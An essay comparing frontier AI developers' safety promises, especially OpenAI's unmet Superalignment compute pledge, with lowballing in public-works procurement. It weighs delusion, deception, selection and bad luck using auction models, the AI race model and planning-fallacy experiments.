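# Competitive pressure and optimistic safety promises by frontier AI developers

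## Optimistic bids, safety promises and the explanations to be tested

Lowballing means offering, knowingly or not, a price, a date or an estimate of risk that is more favourable than the true expected one. Economists and planning researchers have studied it mostly in public works, where firms and local governments compete for money before anyone knows what the work will cost. Frontier AI developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also make public promises about safety while competing for researchers, customers and the goodwill of regulators.

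The Sydney Opera House is a famous case from public works. Estimates in 1957 put the cost at A$7 million and completion in January 1963, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Surprising Story of the Sydney Opera House's Construction*. The building opened in October 1973, and Museums of History NSW gives a final cost of A$102 million. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the first budget as political, set low to win approval before an election. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, started construction before the drawings were finished or all the money was in place. A later premier recalled Cahill's instruction to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this".

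On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, based on half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to that share. In 2026 Tech Brew, a business newsletter, relayed a finding by The New Yorker that the true figure was around 1% to 2%.

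In both cases, someone promised more than they delivered when a good promise could benefit them. The question is whether AI developers' safety promises in general show this pattern, which is familiar from competitive bidding, and what causes it where it appears. Those making the promises may be fooling themselves or misleading others. Or the promises may all be honest, and the people choosing among them may favour the most hopeful.

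### How a low bid wins, and what happens afterwards

Public bodies normally buy through a tender. The buyer publishes a description of the work, the rules for choosing among offers and a deadline. Firms submit bids, and the buyer scores them and awards the contract to the cheapest bid or the one with the best combination of price and quality. Before the award, the buyer can walk away from any bidder. Afterwards, it has only one supplier, may have a half-finished project, and is reluctant to start again, so the winner has the advantage in any renegotiation.

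Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that contractors who expect compensation for later changes will bid as low as they can, then make the money back by overpricing the extra work that almost always turns up. They call this the "winner's blessing", a play on the winner's curse, which is the tendency for auctions to be won by the bidder who erred most in the buyer's favour. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, calls the practice "buying-in". FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* describes it as submitting an offer below anticipated costs and expecting either to raise the contract amount after the award or to recover the loss through overpriced follow-on contracts. The definition depends on what the bidder expects, so a firm that submits the same low figure believing it will cover the costs has not bought in.

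The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) limits the changes themselves. A buyer may give necessary extra work to the original contractor without a new tender if switching contractors is unworkable and would cause serious inconvenience or expense. The buyer may also adapt a contract to events that a diligent buyer could not have foreseen. In either case, the price may rise by no more than 50% of the original contract value. This cap applies to each change separately, so two changes could double the price, although the law forbids a series of changes designed to evade the rules. For other changes, the buyer must generally hold a new tender if the new terms might have let a different bidder win had they been in the original tender.

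A project often passes the point of no return well before anyone signs a contract. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed Swedish road and rail projects from their first appearance in a national plan to completion. The government decides separately on each of three planning stages and can stop a project at any of them. It very rarely does, even when estimated costs rise, and most of the rise comes before construction begins. In Sydney, too, the low figure had its effect early. The premier published the low budget, while the 233 entrants in the architectural competition competed on design. In this kind of contest, promoters compete for approval and funds, which is closer to an AI lab's position than a sealed-bid auction is.

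### What AI developers promise, and to whom

A safety commitment is a public statement by a developer that it will take a safety measure, either outright or under stated conditions. The simplest commitments name a measure, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or publishing the results. Others are conditional, such as a promise to pause if required safeguards are not ready. This promise may appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic made such a promise and later dropped it. Developers also promise resources, as OpenAI did with its computing power. When they set a date for a commitment or a goal, it becomes a safety timeline.

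The audiences overlap. OpenAI addressed its announcement most openly to recruits, asking for "excellent ML researchers and engineers" in the opening lines and inviting applications in the last section. Customers, legislators and journalists could also read it, and a company that says its technology might lead to human extinction has reason to want to reassure them.

How binding a promise of this sort is depends on its wording. OpenAI said it was already dedicating the computing power, but presented the four-year timeline only as an "incredibly ambitious" goal that it did not guarantee. A footnote defined success in meeting that goal as including evidence that would convince the machine learning and safety community, but OpenAI set no similar test for the resource pledge. The pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, based on what the company had secured by July 2023, so it would become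 a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. OpenAI dedicated the pledged computing power to superintelligence alignment, a problem on which it expected "many teams" to work, and did not explicitly say that the new team would get all of it.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, the team could have received almost nothing until mid-2026 without a breach of the pledge.

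### Four explanations

Delusion is sincere over-optimism, in which the promiser believes the estimate. The best-known form is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time or cost of one's own task despite knowing that similar tasks ran over. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Nobody was trying to win anything with these estimates. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had just given one of them, how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

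Deception, or strategic misrepresentation, means stating a more favourable estimate than one believes in order to be chosen. "You will often as a planner know the real costs," a British transport planner told interviewers, adding that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In the United States, the planning scholar Martin Wachs met a young planner who had forecast two to three thousand daily passengers for a rail extension. An elected county supervisor wanted twelve to fifteen thousand, enough to justify a federal grant, and when the planner refused, he asked her superior to find somebody else. In another case Wachs described, a politician whose pressure had inflated the forecasts later told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. It is not always obvious whose belief counts, because in a large organisation one person may hold the honest estimate while another, who has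 never seen it, makes the announcement.

Selection can make winning bids too low even when no bidder is lying or self-deluded. Suppose ten firms estimate the cost of the same tunnel, some too high and some too low, but right on average. If the buyer takes the lowest bid, the winner is probably one of the firms that erred low, so the tunnel will tend to cost more than the winning estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove with a formal model that such a bias arises whenever forecasts influence which projects go ahead.

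The last candidate explanation is bad luck or changed circumstances, where the promise was reasonable when it was made but conditions later changed. Managers usually prefer this account. Flyvbjerg replies that nobody can predict which geological or safety problem will strike a given project, but planners can use experience from other projects to estimate the risk that some problem will occur, so leaving that risk out is a forecasting error. Eliasson points out that planners also change projects intentionally during design, so the final cost may be for a different and possibly better project. A lab that abandons a research plan because it has learned something could say the same, provided the new plan serves the original purpose.

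All four explanations can operate at once, and the dispute is over how much each contributes. Flyvbjerg argued in 2005 that honest errors would scatter around zero, but most of the errors in his data did not. He also found it incredible that a whole profession could stay deluded for the 70 years his cost data covered, so he concluded that deception was the main cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that the first argument fails because selection alone can push the errors of completed projects to one side, though they accept that there is also substantial evidence of deliberate deception. In 2024, Eliasson still found no consensus on the most important causes.

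Even the Opera House's overrun has no single explanation. Kim Utzon, who is the architect's son and so not a neutral witness, said the published budget was an eighth of the real one, which would put the real budget at about A$56 million. The final cost was more than 80% above even that figure, and the premier's low budget cannot explain that excess.

### Feedback and incentives

Flyvbjerg's argument about learning assumes that forecasters find out when they are wrong. Four years later, he, Garbuio and Lovallo argued that whether they do depends on the kind of forecast. They sorted forecasts in a grid by whether feedback is good and whether incentives are aligned. Feedback is good when similar problems recur often and outcomes are quick and clear. Incentives are aligned when the forecaster has nothing to gain from misleading the people who rely on the forecast.

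| | Good feedback | Poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned incentives** | Few errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (start-ups whose founders own them) |
| **Misaligned incentives** | Deception (release dates for computer games) | Delusion and deception together (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

Meteorologists have no reason to lie, and they learn the next day whether it rained. Founders who own their companies would mostly be deceiving themselves if they exaggerated their chances, yet a third of them regard success as certain in a field where over 80% of ventures fail. Games companies release titles often enough to know how late they run, but they still announce dates they miss, to discourage customers from buying a rival's product. Flyvbjerg and colleagues classify this as cheap talk, a statement that a company can make and later go back on without penalty.

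They support the incentive half of the grid by comparing rail with roads. Rail projects typically compete with one another for discretionary grants, while road money tends to come as a block. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of wrong traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road-building is also more common, which gives planners more chances to learn, but learning alone would hardly explain why people admit to slanting rail forecasts and not road forecasts.

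AI safety promises belong mostly in the lower row. Flyvbjerg and colleagues associate deception with conditions such as unequal information, different time horizons and blurred accountability, all of which are easy to find at an AI lab. A lab benefits from a promise when it announces it, but has to keep it later. Outsiders cannot see how a company divides its chips. Kahn reported that when OpenAI's leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests for more chips, the vice president of research delivered the news, while the chief technology officer and others took part in the decisions, so it is hard to say who broke the promise. The head of a lab would, however, suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, and so has a stronger stake in the outcome than most builders have in a bridge. That is a reason to want safe AI, but only a weak reason to publish accurate promises about it.

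The promises differ in how much feedback they get. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so a four-year estimate for doing it has no track record behind it and can't be checked early, much like the estimates for concert halls. A pledge to publish a test report with every new model comes due repeatedly and anyone can check it, so it is more like a game's release date. The 20% pledge also belongs in this second group. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and its managers set the team's share themselves, so they did not have to forecast it. They may well have misjudged how badly other teams would want the same chips, but the planning fallacy is a weak excuse for missing a number that one controls.

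Flyvbjerg's old argument against delusion is also weaker here. Frontier labs have been making safety promises for a few years rather than seventy, so they may be sincerely wrong because they have not yet had time to learn. The grid has no separate cell for selection or bad luck, which can occur in any of the four.

### What each explanation predicts

Applied to AI labs, the explanations lead to different expectations, some of which outsiders can check.

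- Under delusion, private forecasts match public ones. The optimism should also be general, so that a lab's dates for new capabilities slip as its safety dates do.
- Under deception, private forecasts are gloomier than public ones, and the promiser prepares exits in advance. An exit may be an escape clause, meaning a term that lets the promiser drop or weaken a commitment under stated conditions such as a rival's conduct. It may also be a quantity that nobody defines.
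- Under selection, private and public forecasts match again, but the gap between promise and delivery grows with the number of rivals, and the developers that staff and customers did not choose show less of it.
- Under bad luck or changed circumstances, some promises turn out too cautious, and an identifiable event comes between the promise and the failure.

Several of these signs are ambiguous. The 20% may have been left undefined to provide a way out later, or because the blog post was written in a hurry. Labs also have reasons to oversell their capabilities, for example to investors, so capability dates that slip alongside safety dates are compatible with deception about both. If capabilities arrive on time while safety work runs late, general optimism looks like a poor explanation, but the cause might be how money was spent rather than what anyone believed at the start.

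The Superalignment team's history shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a staff revolt. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team had more trouble getting computing power after this, and Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its allocation. This is reasonable evidence that changed circumstances were responsible. But another source said that the shortage had plagued the team from the beginning, which the events of November cannot explain. Neither account shows what OpenAI's leaders expected in July 2023, which is what would distinguish delusion from deception.

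### Where the comparison is weak

Thousands of researchers, customers and officials choose among AI labs, rather than a single buyer awarding a contract. Safety is only one of their many reasons, and several labs can win at once. This weakens the selection effect but doesn't remove it, because Eliasson and Fosgerau's result requires only that a better-looking forecast raises the chance of being chosen. Labs compete for a researcher with several job offers much as bidders compete for a contract. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, wrote on leaving that he had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He is an imperfect example, because he was already OpenAI's head of alignment when the company made the pledge, and he co-wrote the announcement.

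The looser contest among AI labs is easier to study in one way, because the labs that a researcher or customer turns down keep operating, and their promises can also be compared with their conduct. By contrast, a government that takes bids for a bridge never learns what a rejected bidder's bridge would have cost.

Shortfalls in safety promises are harder to measure than construction overruns, which can all be measured in money and months. Few safety promises contain a number, and the Superalignment pledge didn't explain how to calculate the one it gave. Unlike a late opera house, which eventually opens, a safety promise can also lapse without anyone having to announce it.

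A contractor needs the buyer's agreement to change the terms of a contract, and a European buyer may have to hold a new tender. An AI developer can usually rewrite its safety pledge alone, with no new tender for the people who relied on the old version. They can leave, but leaving may be expensive. Kahn reported that when Leike resigned, OpenAI's separation agreements allowed the company to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was already changing the paperwork.

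## Economic models of why the chosen promise is too optimistic

Economists have separately modelled several ways that competition can make the winning promise too optimistic. The models differ mainly in what the promiser believes. An honest bidder can win with a bid that is too low simply because the buyer picks the lowest bid. A calculating bidder can bid below cost because it expects to recover the difference later, or because somebody else will bear the loss. When exaggeration carries no penalty, all the rivals may exaggerate without fooling anyone.

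### Picking the lowest of several honest estimates

Suppose a tunnel will cost 100 whoever builds it, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The estimates are right on average. If there are n of them, they cut the 40-point range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the lowest estimate lies on average 40/(n + 1) above 80. Written another way, the expected lowest estimate is

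100 − 20(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which gives 93.3 for two bidders, 86.7 for five and 83.6 for ten. If the firms simply bid their estimates, a buyer who takes the lowest of five bids should expect the tunnel to cost 13.3 more than the winning price. The first few rivals do most of the damage. Going from five bidders to ten adds only another 3 to the gap.

A rational bidder corrects for this before bidding. The firm has to build the tunnel only if it wins, so it should work out the expected cost on the assumption that its own estimate was the lowest. With four rivals, it should add 13.3 to its engineers' estimate, so that an estimate of 90 becomes an expected cost of 103.3, and then add a margin for profit. The correction grows with the number of rivals, so the lowest price at which a firm can expect to break even rises too, contrary to the instinct to bid lower against more competitors. Economists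 have tested in the laboratory whether people make this correction, but people have a reason to make it only if they pay for their own mistakes, and a planner who forecasts the cost of a railway usually doesn't.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's theorem covers forecasts that nobody has corrected in this way. In their model each candidate project has a true payoff X, which people learn only by building it, and a forecast payoff Y. Across all candidates the forecasts are right on average. Whether a project goes ahead depends on how far Y exceeds a cutoff c, and also on a random term that stands for everything else that sways the decision. They prove four propositions:

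- Among the projects that go ahead, the forecast payoff is higher on average than the true one.
- Raising the cutoff c makes this bias larger.
- If the forecast equals the true payoff plus an independent error, the bias is smaller for projects that turn out better.
- If better projects tend to get better forecasts, the chosen projects are still better on average than a random one, and more so as the cutoff rises.

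In the tunnel example, a stricter cutoff increases the average overrun. If the buyer accepts any estimate below 110, the accepted estimates average 95 and the average overrun is 5. If the buyer accepts only estimates below 90, they average 85 and the average overrun triples to 15. The tunnel costs 100 either way, so the stricter rule only selects estimates that are further below the true cost. Real projects, however, differ in quality, so a more demanding buyer gets better projects but also bigger disappointments.

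The reason for the proposition about better projects is that a poor project needs a flattering forecast to be approved, while an excellent one would be approved with almost any forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau offer the proposition as a testable prediction, because checking it requires data only on completed projects. Confirming it would not settle the argument with Flyvbjerg, though, since the promoters of poor projects also have the most reason to mislead.

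To find out how large the bias could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random forecasting errors, and chose the 100 projects with the best predicted ratio of benefits to costs. With errors of 30% (one standard deviation), the chosen projects cost about 15% more than forecast. With errors of 50%, the overrun was around 30%. They then copied the list ten times and varied the share of projects chosen. When one in ten was chosen, with errors of 40%, the forecasts underestimated costs by almost 40%. The bias also grew when they made the candidates more alike, because luck then had a larger effect on the ranking.

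Average overruns in the 21 studies that Eliasson and Fosgerau cite range from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of this size. But they had to assume the size of the forecasting errors, because they had no data pairing forecasts with outcomes for rejected projects. The simulation also assumes that forecasts influence decisions, and some studies of road planning found little or no sign that benefit-cost ratios did. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost by itself nearly always influences decisions, because money is scarce.

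### Bidding low and recovering the money later

Now suppose every bidder knows that the tunnel will cost exactly 100, so that nobody can win by mistake. Each expects that once work has begun it will be able to extract an extra payment r, with probability q. The break-even bid b then satisfies b + qr = 100, or

b = 100 − qr.

If r is 30 and q is 0.8, the firm breaks even at 76. Competition pushes bids down to 76, because a firm that bids 100 loses to one that bids 90, which loses to one that bids 76. The buyer ends up paying 106 four times out of five, and 76 otherwise.

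On average the buyer pays 100, the true cost. In this simple case, lower bids offset the contractors' later gains, so a buyer who expects the renegotiation loses nothing. But low bids can still do harm, because a parliament may approve a tunnel at 76 that it would have refused at 100. Bidders may also differ in how well they renegotiate. A firm that could do the work for 90 and expects no extras will lose to a firm that needs 100 and bids 76, and the buyer then pays 10 more than necessary. *Renegotiation and Discrimination in Symmetric Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum, 2021) models a buyer with a favourite supplier that will do better than its rivals in later bargaining. The favourite therefore bids more aggressively, even though the rules treat all bidders alike.

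Flyvbjerg and colleagues' "winner's blessing" adds selection to this calculation. They expect the bidder who most underestimates the true cost to win, and if that firm can charge for changes, the buyer pays for the error. Formal limits on budget increases may not prevent this. The Sydney Opera House Act of 1960 required Parliament to amend the law for every 10% increase in the budget, but the budget still went up.

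The two biases add up, and the size of the total gap doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose five bidders have honest but noisy estimates, forget to correct for the winner's curse, and each take off 24 for expected extras. The winning bid then averages 62.7. An auditor who later sees a bill of 100 cannot tell from the figures that 13.3 of the gap came from estimation error and 24 from the deliberate discount.

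The winner's bargaining advantage can also grow as the work goes on. *Competition and Cost Overruns. Optimal Misspecification of Procurement Contracts* (Ganuza, 1998) summarises models from the 1980s in which a project has several stages and most of its benefits arrive only when it is finished. The buyer's threat to stop is credible at the beginning but much less credible near the end, so the price rises from one stage to the next even if all the stages cost the same to build.

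In Ganuza's own model, the buyer is partly responsible for overruns. Each contractor specialises in a certain design, and its costs rise the further a project departs from that design. Before the auction, the buyer decides how much to spend on working out the right design. A precise specification makes it clear which contractor suits the project best, so that contractor can charge more. A vague one makes the contractors look more alike, so they compete harder. The buyer therefore chooses to specify too little, and accepts that it will have to change the design and pay extra later. In a perfectly competitive market it would have no reason to do this, because no contractor could charge a premium. Overruns in this model therefore come from too little competition, whereas overruns caused by selection grow as more rivals enter.

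### Bidders with little to lose

A bidder may also bid low because, if the job goes wrong, it will go out of business instead of covering the loss. Chillemi and Mezzetti (2013), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, credit Spulber (1990), in *Auctions and Contract Enforcement*, with first noting that auctions can encourage contractors to default when costs overrun. Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, work out which firms will bid this way.

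Suppose a job will cost either 70 or 130, with equal probability. A firm with assets of at least 30 can cover the loss if the cost is 130, so its break-even bid is 100. A firm with assets of 10 can bid 80. If the cost is 70, it makes a profit of 10 and is worth 20. If the cost is 130, it loses its 10 and closes, leaving the buyer with an unfinished project. On average it is worth 10, the same as before. A firm with no assets can bid 70, so it wins the job with the lowest bid and goes bankrupt half the time.

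More bidders make this more likely. If one firm in five is too poor to survive the bad outcome, the chance that such a firm wins is 36% with two bidders, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Calveras and colleagues warn against concluding that competition is bad in practice, because they assume that all firms are equally efficient, while an extra bidder might be able to build for less.

The poor firm in this example knows the odds and will charge 80 if it survives, so it is neither deluded nor, strictly speaking, lying.

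Redesigning the rule for awarding the contract does not solve the problem. *Limited Liability and Mechanism Design in Procurement* (Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk, 2009) shows that if the buyer cannot see the firms' assets and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything, poorer firms are at least as likely to win as richer ones under any workable rule. A price that attracts a rich firm is even more attractive to a poor one, which would bear less of any loss. The buyer can give every firm an equal chance, for instance by posting a fixed price and drawing lots, but it cannot favour the financially sound firms. One response is to require performance bonds, which make a third party liable if the contractor fails to deliver.

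*Procurement and Accidents* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2014) presents the procurement model closest to the AI case, because it includes harm to outsiders. The winning firm chooses how much care to take, and more care means fewer accidents. If an accident happens and the firm took less care than the law requires, it must pay for the harm, up to the value of its assets.

In their worked example, an accident does harm of 100, and the law requires 25 worth of care, which leaves a 50% chance of an accident. A rich firm obeys the law and must charge 25 above its building costs. A firm with assets of 1 does better by ignoring the law. It spends 1 on care and has a 90% chance of an accident, but it needs to charge only 19 above its building costs because the most it can lose in an accident is that margin plus its assets. It can therefore underbid the rich firm by 6 and win even if it is a slightly worse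 builder.

If the law had required only 15 worth of care, the poor firm would have found it cheapest to obey, and both firms would have bid the same amount. Under a tougher standard, the project can go to a firm that ignores the standard, which Ganuza and Gomez call the "liability curse."

### Promises that cost nothing

A contractor that submits a bid has at least offered to work at that price, but many promises don't commit the promiser to anything. Flyvbjerg and colleagues, for example, class computer-game release dates as cheap talk.

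Suppose five labs each spend 10% of their computing power on safety. Researchers want to join whichever lab spends the most, but they can't check what any lab spends. If they believed every announcement, a lab could attract them all by announcing 15%, until a rival announced 20%. Researchers would soon learn that labs announce about twice the real figure, and would halve whatever they heard. The exaggeration would then fool no one, but no lab could safely stop, because researchers would take a truthful announcement of 10% to mean 5%.

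The inflation settles at some level only if bigger exaggerations carry a bigger risk, such as a leak or ridicule. Otherwise, any rival can safely top any announcement, and the researchers do best to ignore them all, which game theorists call babbling. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing. For example, a lab that specialises in safety wants recruits who care about it, while a lab that neglects safety may not want employees who will complain. In the standard theory, a speaker in this position can convey rough categories, such as "a lot" or "a little", but not exact amounts.

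Cheap talk and strategic lowballing both involve deliberate exaggeration, but they do different harm. A lowball bid works best on people who believe it. With cheap talk, listeners who correctly discount what labs say can no longer tell a careful lab from a careless one, so a careful lab gains less from being careful.

### Which assumptions hold for AI labs

This selection effect occurs only if the promise is an uncertain estimate, such as a date for solving a research problem, and the audience tends to favour hopeful estimates. The effect is weaker when researchers also have other reasons for choosing a lab. If researchers follow the most optimistic of five promises half the time and otherwise choose at random, the bias in the tunnel example falls from 13.3 to 6.7. Labs also have little reason to correct for the winner's curse, because a lab that wins a recruit by promising too early a date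 still keeps the recruit, whereas a contractor that wins a job by bidding too low loses money on it.

Some of the selection may have happened before any lab announced anything. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that even a project that looks unique has usually survived a long screening in which promoters gave up on many others. People who thought it would take decades to make powerful AI safe had less reason to found or join a company building it. The labs' leaders may therefore have been selected for optimism, and any delusion they have may itself be a result of that selection.

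Selection explains much less about resource pledges such as OpenAI's 20% commitment, because the company only had to estimate how willing it would be to provide those resources later.

The lowballing model fits such pledges better, with goodwill in place of a contract. Suppose a pledge would cost a lab 100 to keep and bring in recruits and goodwill worth 30. A lab that had to keep the pledge would not make it. Now suppose the lab sees an 80% chance that it can drop the pledge before spending anything, with embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 5. The expected cost is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, which is less than 30, so the lab gains by making the pledge. These invented numbers illustrate how the option to break a pledge can lead a lab to make it, even when the lab isn't certain it will break it.

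The assumption that the promiser can change the terms fits labs better than contractors, since a lab usually needs nobody's consent. The assumption of break-even bidding fits labs less well, because nothing forces a lab to promise away everything it gains. Reputation also matters more for labs in some respects, because a lab recruits all year round and dropping one pledge makes the next less believable. The loss from embarrassment may therefore be well above 5.

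Ganuza's account of vagueness applies only partly to safety pledges. In his model the buyer writes the specification, whereas a lab writes its own pledge and may leave it vague to keep its options open. A government that asks several labs for voluntary commitments is more like Ganuza's buyer. It may prefer wording broad enough for all of them to sign, even if this leads to disputes later about what the wording means.

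Limited liability clearly applies to the worst risks. No company could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed millions, so in this respect every lab resembles the firm with assets of 1. For smaller harms the labs differ, and the model implies that those with the least to lose will take the most risk. A lab valued in the billions has a lot to lose from an ordinary scandal or lawsuit, while one that is running out of money or falling behind might reasonably gamble. However, these models assume that the firm cares only about its own money, and they leave out its leaders' personal stake in avoiding a catastrophe.

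How well the cheap-talk model fits depends on the wording of the promise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) collects public statements of purpose from several companies. OpenAI wants artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, to benefit "all of humanity". Anthropic wants to build systems "that people can rely on", Microsoft wants its systems to be "worthy of trust", and Google DeepMind wants AI to benefit everyone. A researcher choosing among job offers from these companies would learn almost nothing from the statements about which one takes more care. The model predicts this when a statement is free to make and impossible to check. A pledge to publish a test report avoids this problem because outsiders can check whether the company published it.

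### The AI race model

*Racing to the Precipice* models what AI developers do about safety when they compete, whereas the bidding models concern what people promise. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it as a report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016.

Several teams are racing to build the first transformative AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

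Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the probability that its AI is safe, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to that team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team will hold back if s − d is no more than (1 − e)s, which is true when s is no more than d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. With total enmity and a lead of 0.2, the AI has a 20% probability of being safe. Halving the enmity doubles this to 40%.

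The leading team's average lead shrinks as more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n teams is ahead of the second best by 1/(n + 1) on average. Under total enmity, this is also the average chance of a safe outcome, which is a third with two teams, a sixth with five and an eleventh with ten. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

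Both teams in the two-team race would gain from an enforceable agreement on full safety, unless enmity is total. The leader would still win, and the other team would get 1 − e for certain instead of with probability d/e. Felstead, who cites the model, argues that labs should cooperate on safety testing and research, and that fear of American antitrust law may be discouraging them. The US government could reduce that fear by stating which kinds of cooperation it permits.

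The teams in the model never announce anything, and there are no recruits, customers or regulators to hear them. The model therefore predicts low safety effort but no gap between effort and promises. Explaining a gap requires a reason for teams to promise more than d/e, and the bidding models provide several.

When promises are added to the race model, a lab can break one that it made sincerely. Under total enmity, a lab with a lead of 0.4 can honestly promise a safety level of 0.4. If a rival then cuts that lead to 0.1, the lab's best choice falls to 0.1 and it breaks its promise. The lab can blame changed circumstances, but it knew that it was in a race and could have promised only as much safety as its lead allowed. An escape clause that depends on rivals' conduct may therefore be the most candid part of a commitment, though a lab that meant to deceive would want one too.

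OpenAI's charter, by contrast, commits it to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the model's terms, this is a promise to set e to zero towards such a rival. Rivals who believed the promise could be more careful, but they would first need to know whether OpenAI would count them as value-aligned.

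## Experiments on forecasts, bids and promises under competition

Experimenters can set the true cost of a job, add or remove rivals, and privately ask participants what they expect. This lets them study delusion, deception and selection separately, though mostly with students and for small sums.

### Predictions with nothing to win

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well, or as badly, as it possibly could.

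| Type of prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

On average, the theses took 64% longer than the students' best estimates, and fewer than half the students finished even by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger. Students who predicted later dates generally did finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so the estimates were still informative.

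The students were not competing for anything, but they might have wanted to impress the caller. Buehler and colleagues checked this with 104 other students, who each predicted when they would finish a school project and a private task, such as fixing a bicycle. The researchers told some of them that the study's purpose was to compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74% certain of finishing the school project by the predicted time, but 37% did. The students reported these completion times themselves, whereas the course coordinator had recorded the thesis dates.

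Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the thesis study as evidence of delusion in large projects. The study is good evidence that people can be sincerely over-optimistic with nothing to gain from it, but it can't show how much of an overrun is due to sincere optimism when the forecaster benefits from an optimistic forecast.

Deadlines affected the work much more than the predictions. In the second study, 62 students had a school project with an external deadline. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students predicted they would need 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% met their own prediction. An AI developer's safety timeline is more like the student's prediction than the teacher's deadline, since the developer usually sets the date and nobody outside the company enforces it.

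Buehler and colleagues recorded 78 students thinking aloud while they estimated when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the work made up 71% of the recorded thoughts, past experience 7% and possible problems 3%. However, students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past, so the recordings don't establish that ignoring it caused the errors. A further experiment gives better evidence that it did, because the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences with the current prediction. Knowing about past delays may not be enough without that step. Friesdorf (2019), in a doctoral thesis with 322 participants, found that people who knew how late they had been before were no less optimistic about the next project.

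Students who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake and overestimated the time. Outsiders who doubt a lab's safety timeline may therefore be less prone to the planning fallacy than the lab's staff, but they can be too pessimistic.

### When finishing early pays

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997), in *The Role of Motivated Reasoning in Optimistic Time Predictions*, studied people who wanted to finish early. Taxpayers who expected a refund were more optimistic about when they would file their returns than those who didn't. Refunds weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore also ran a laboratory experiment, offering some participants money for finishing a task quickly. The offer made their predictions more optimistic, and they thought more about their plans and less about their past experience.

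Heather MacDonald's master's thesis from two years earlier, *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (1995), had less clear-cut results. MacDonald timed participants on two sets of anagrams and asked them to predict their time on a third. Some could win a prize for finishing quickly, some for predicting accurately, some for both and some for neither. In the first of two experiments, the accuracy prize made the optimistic bias worse, largely because people took longer over the anagrams, but this did not recur in the second. In the second experiment, the speed prize led people to predict shorter times, but they also worked faster.

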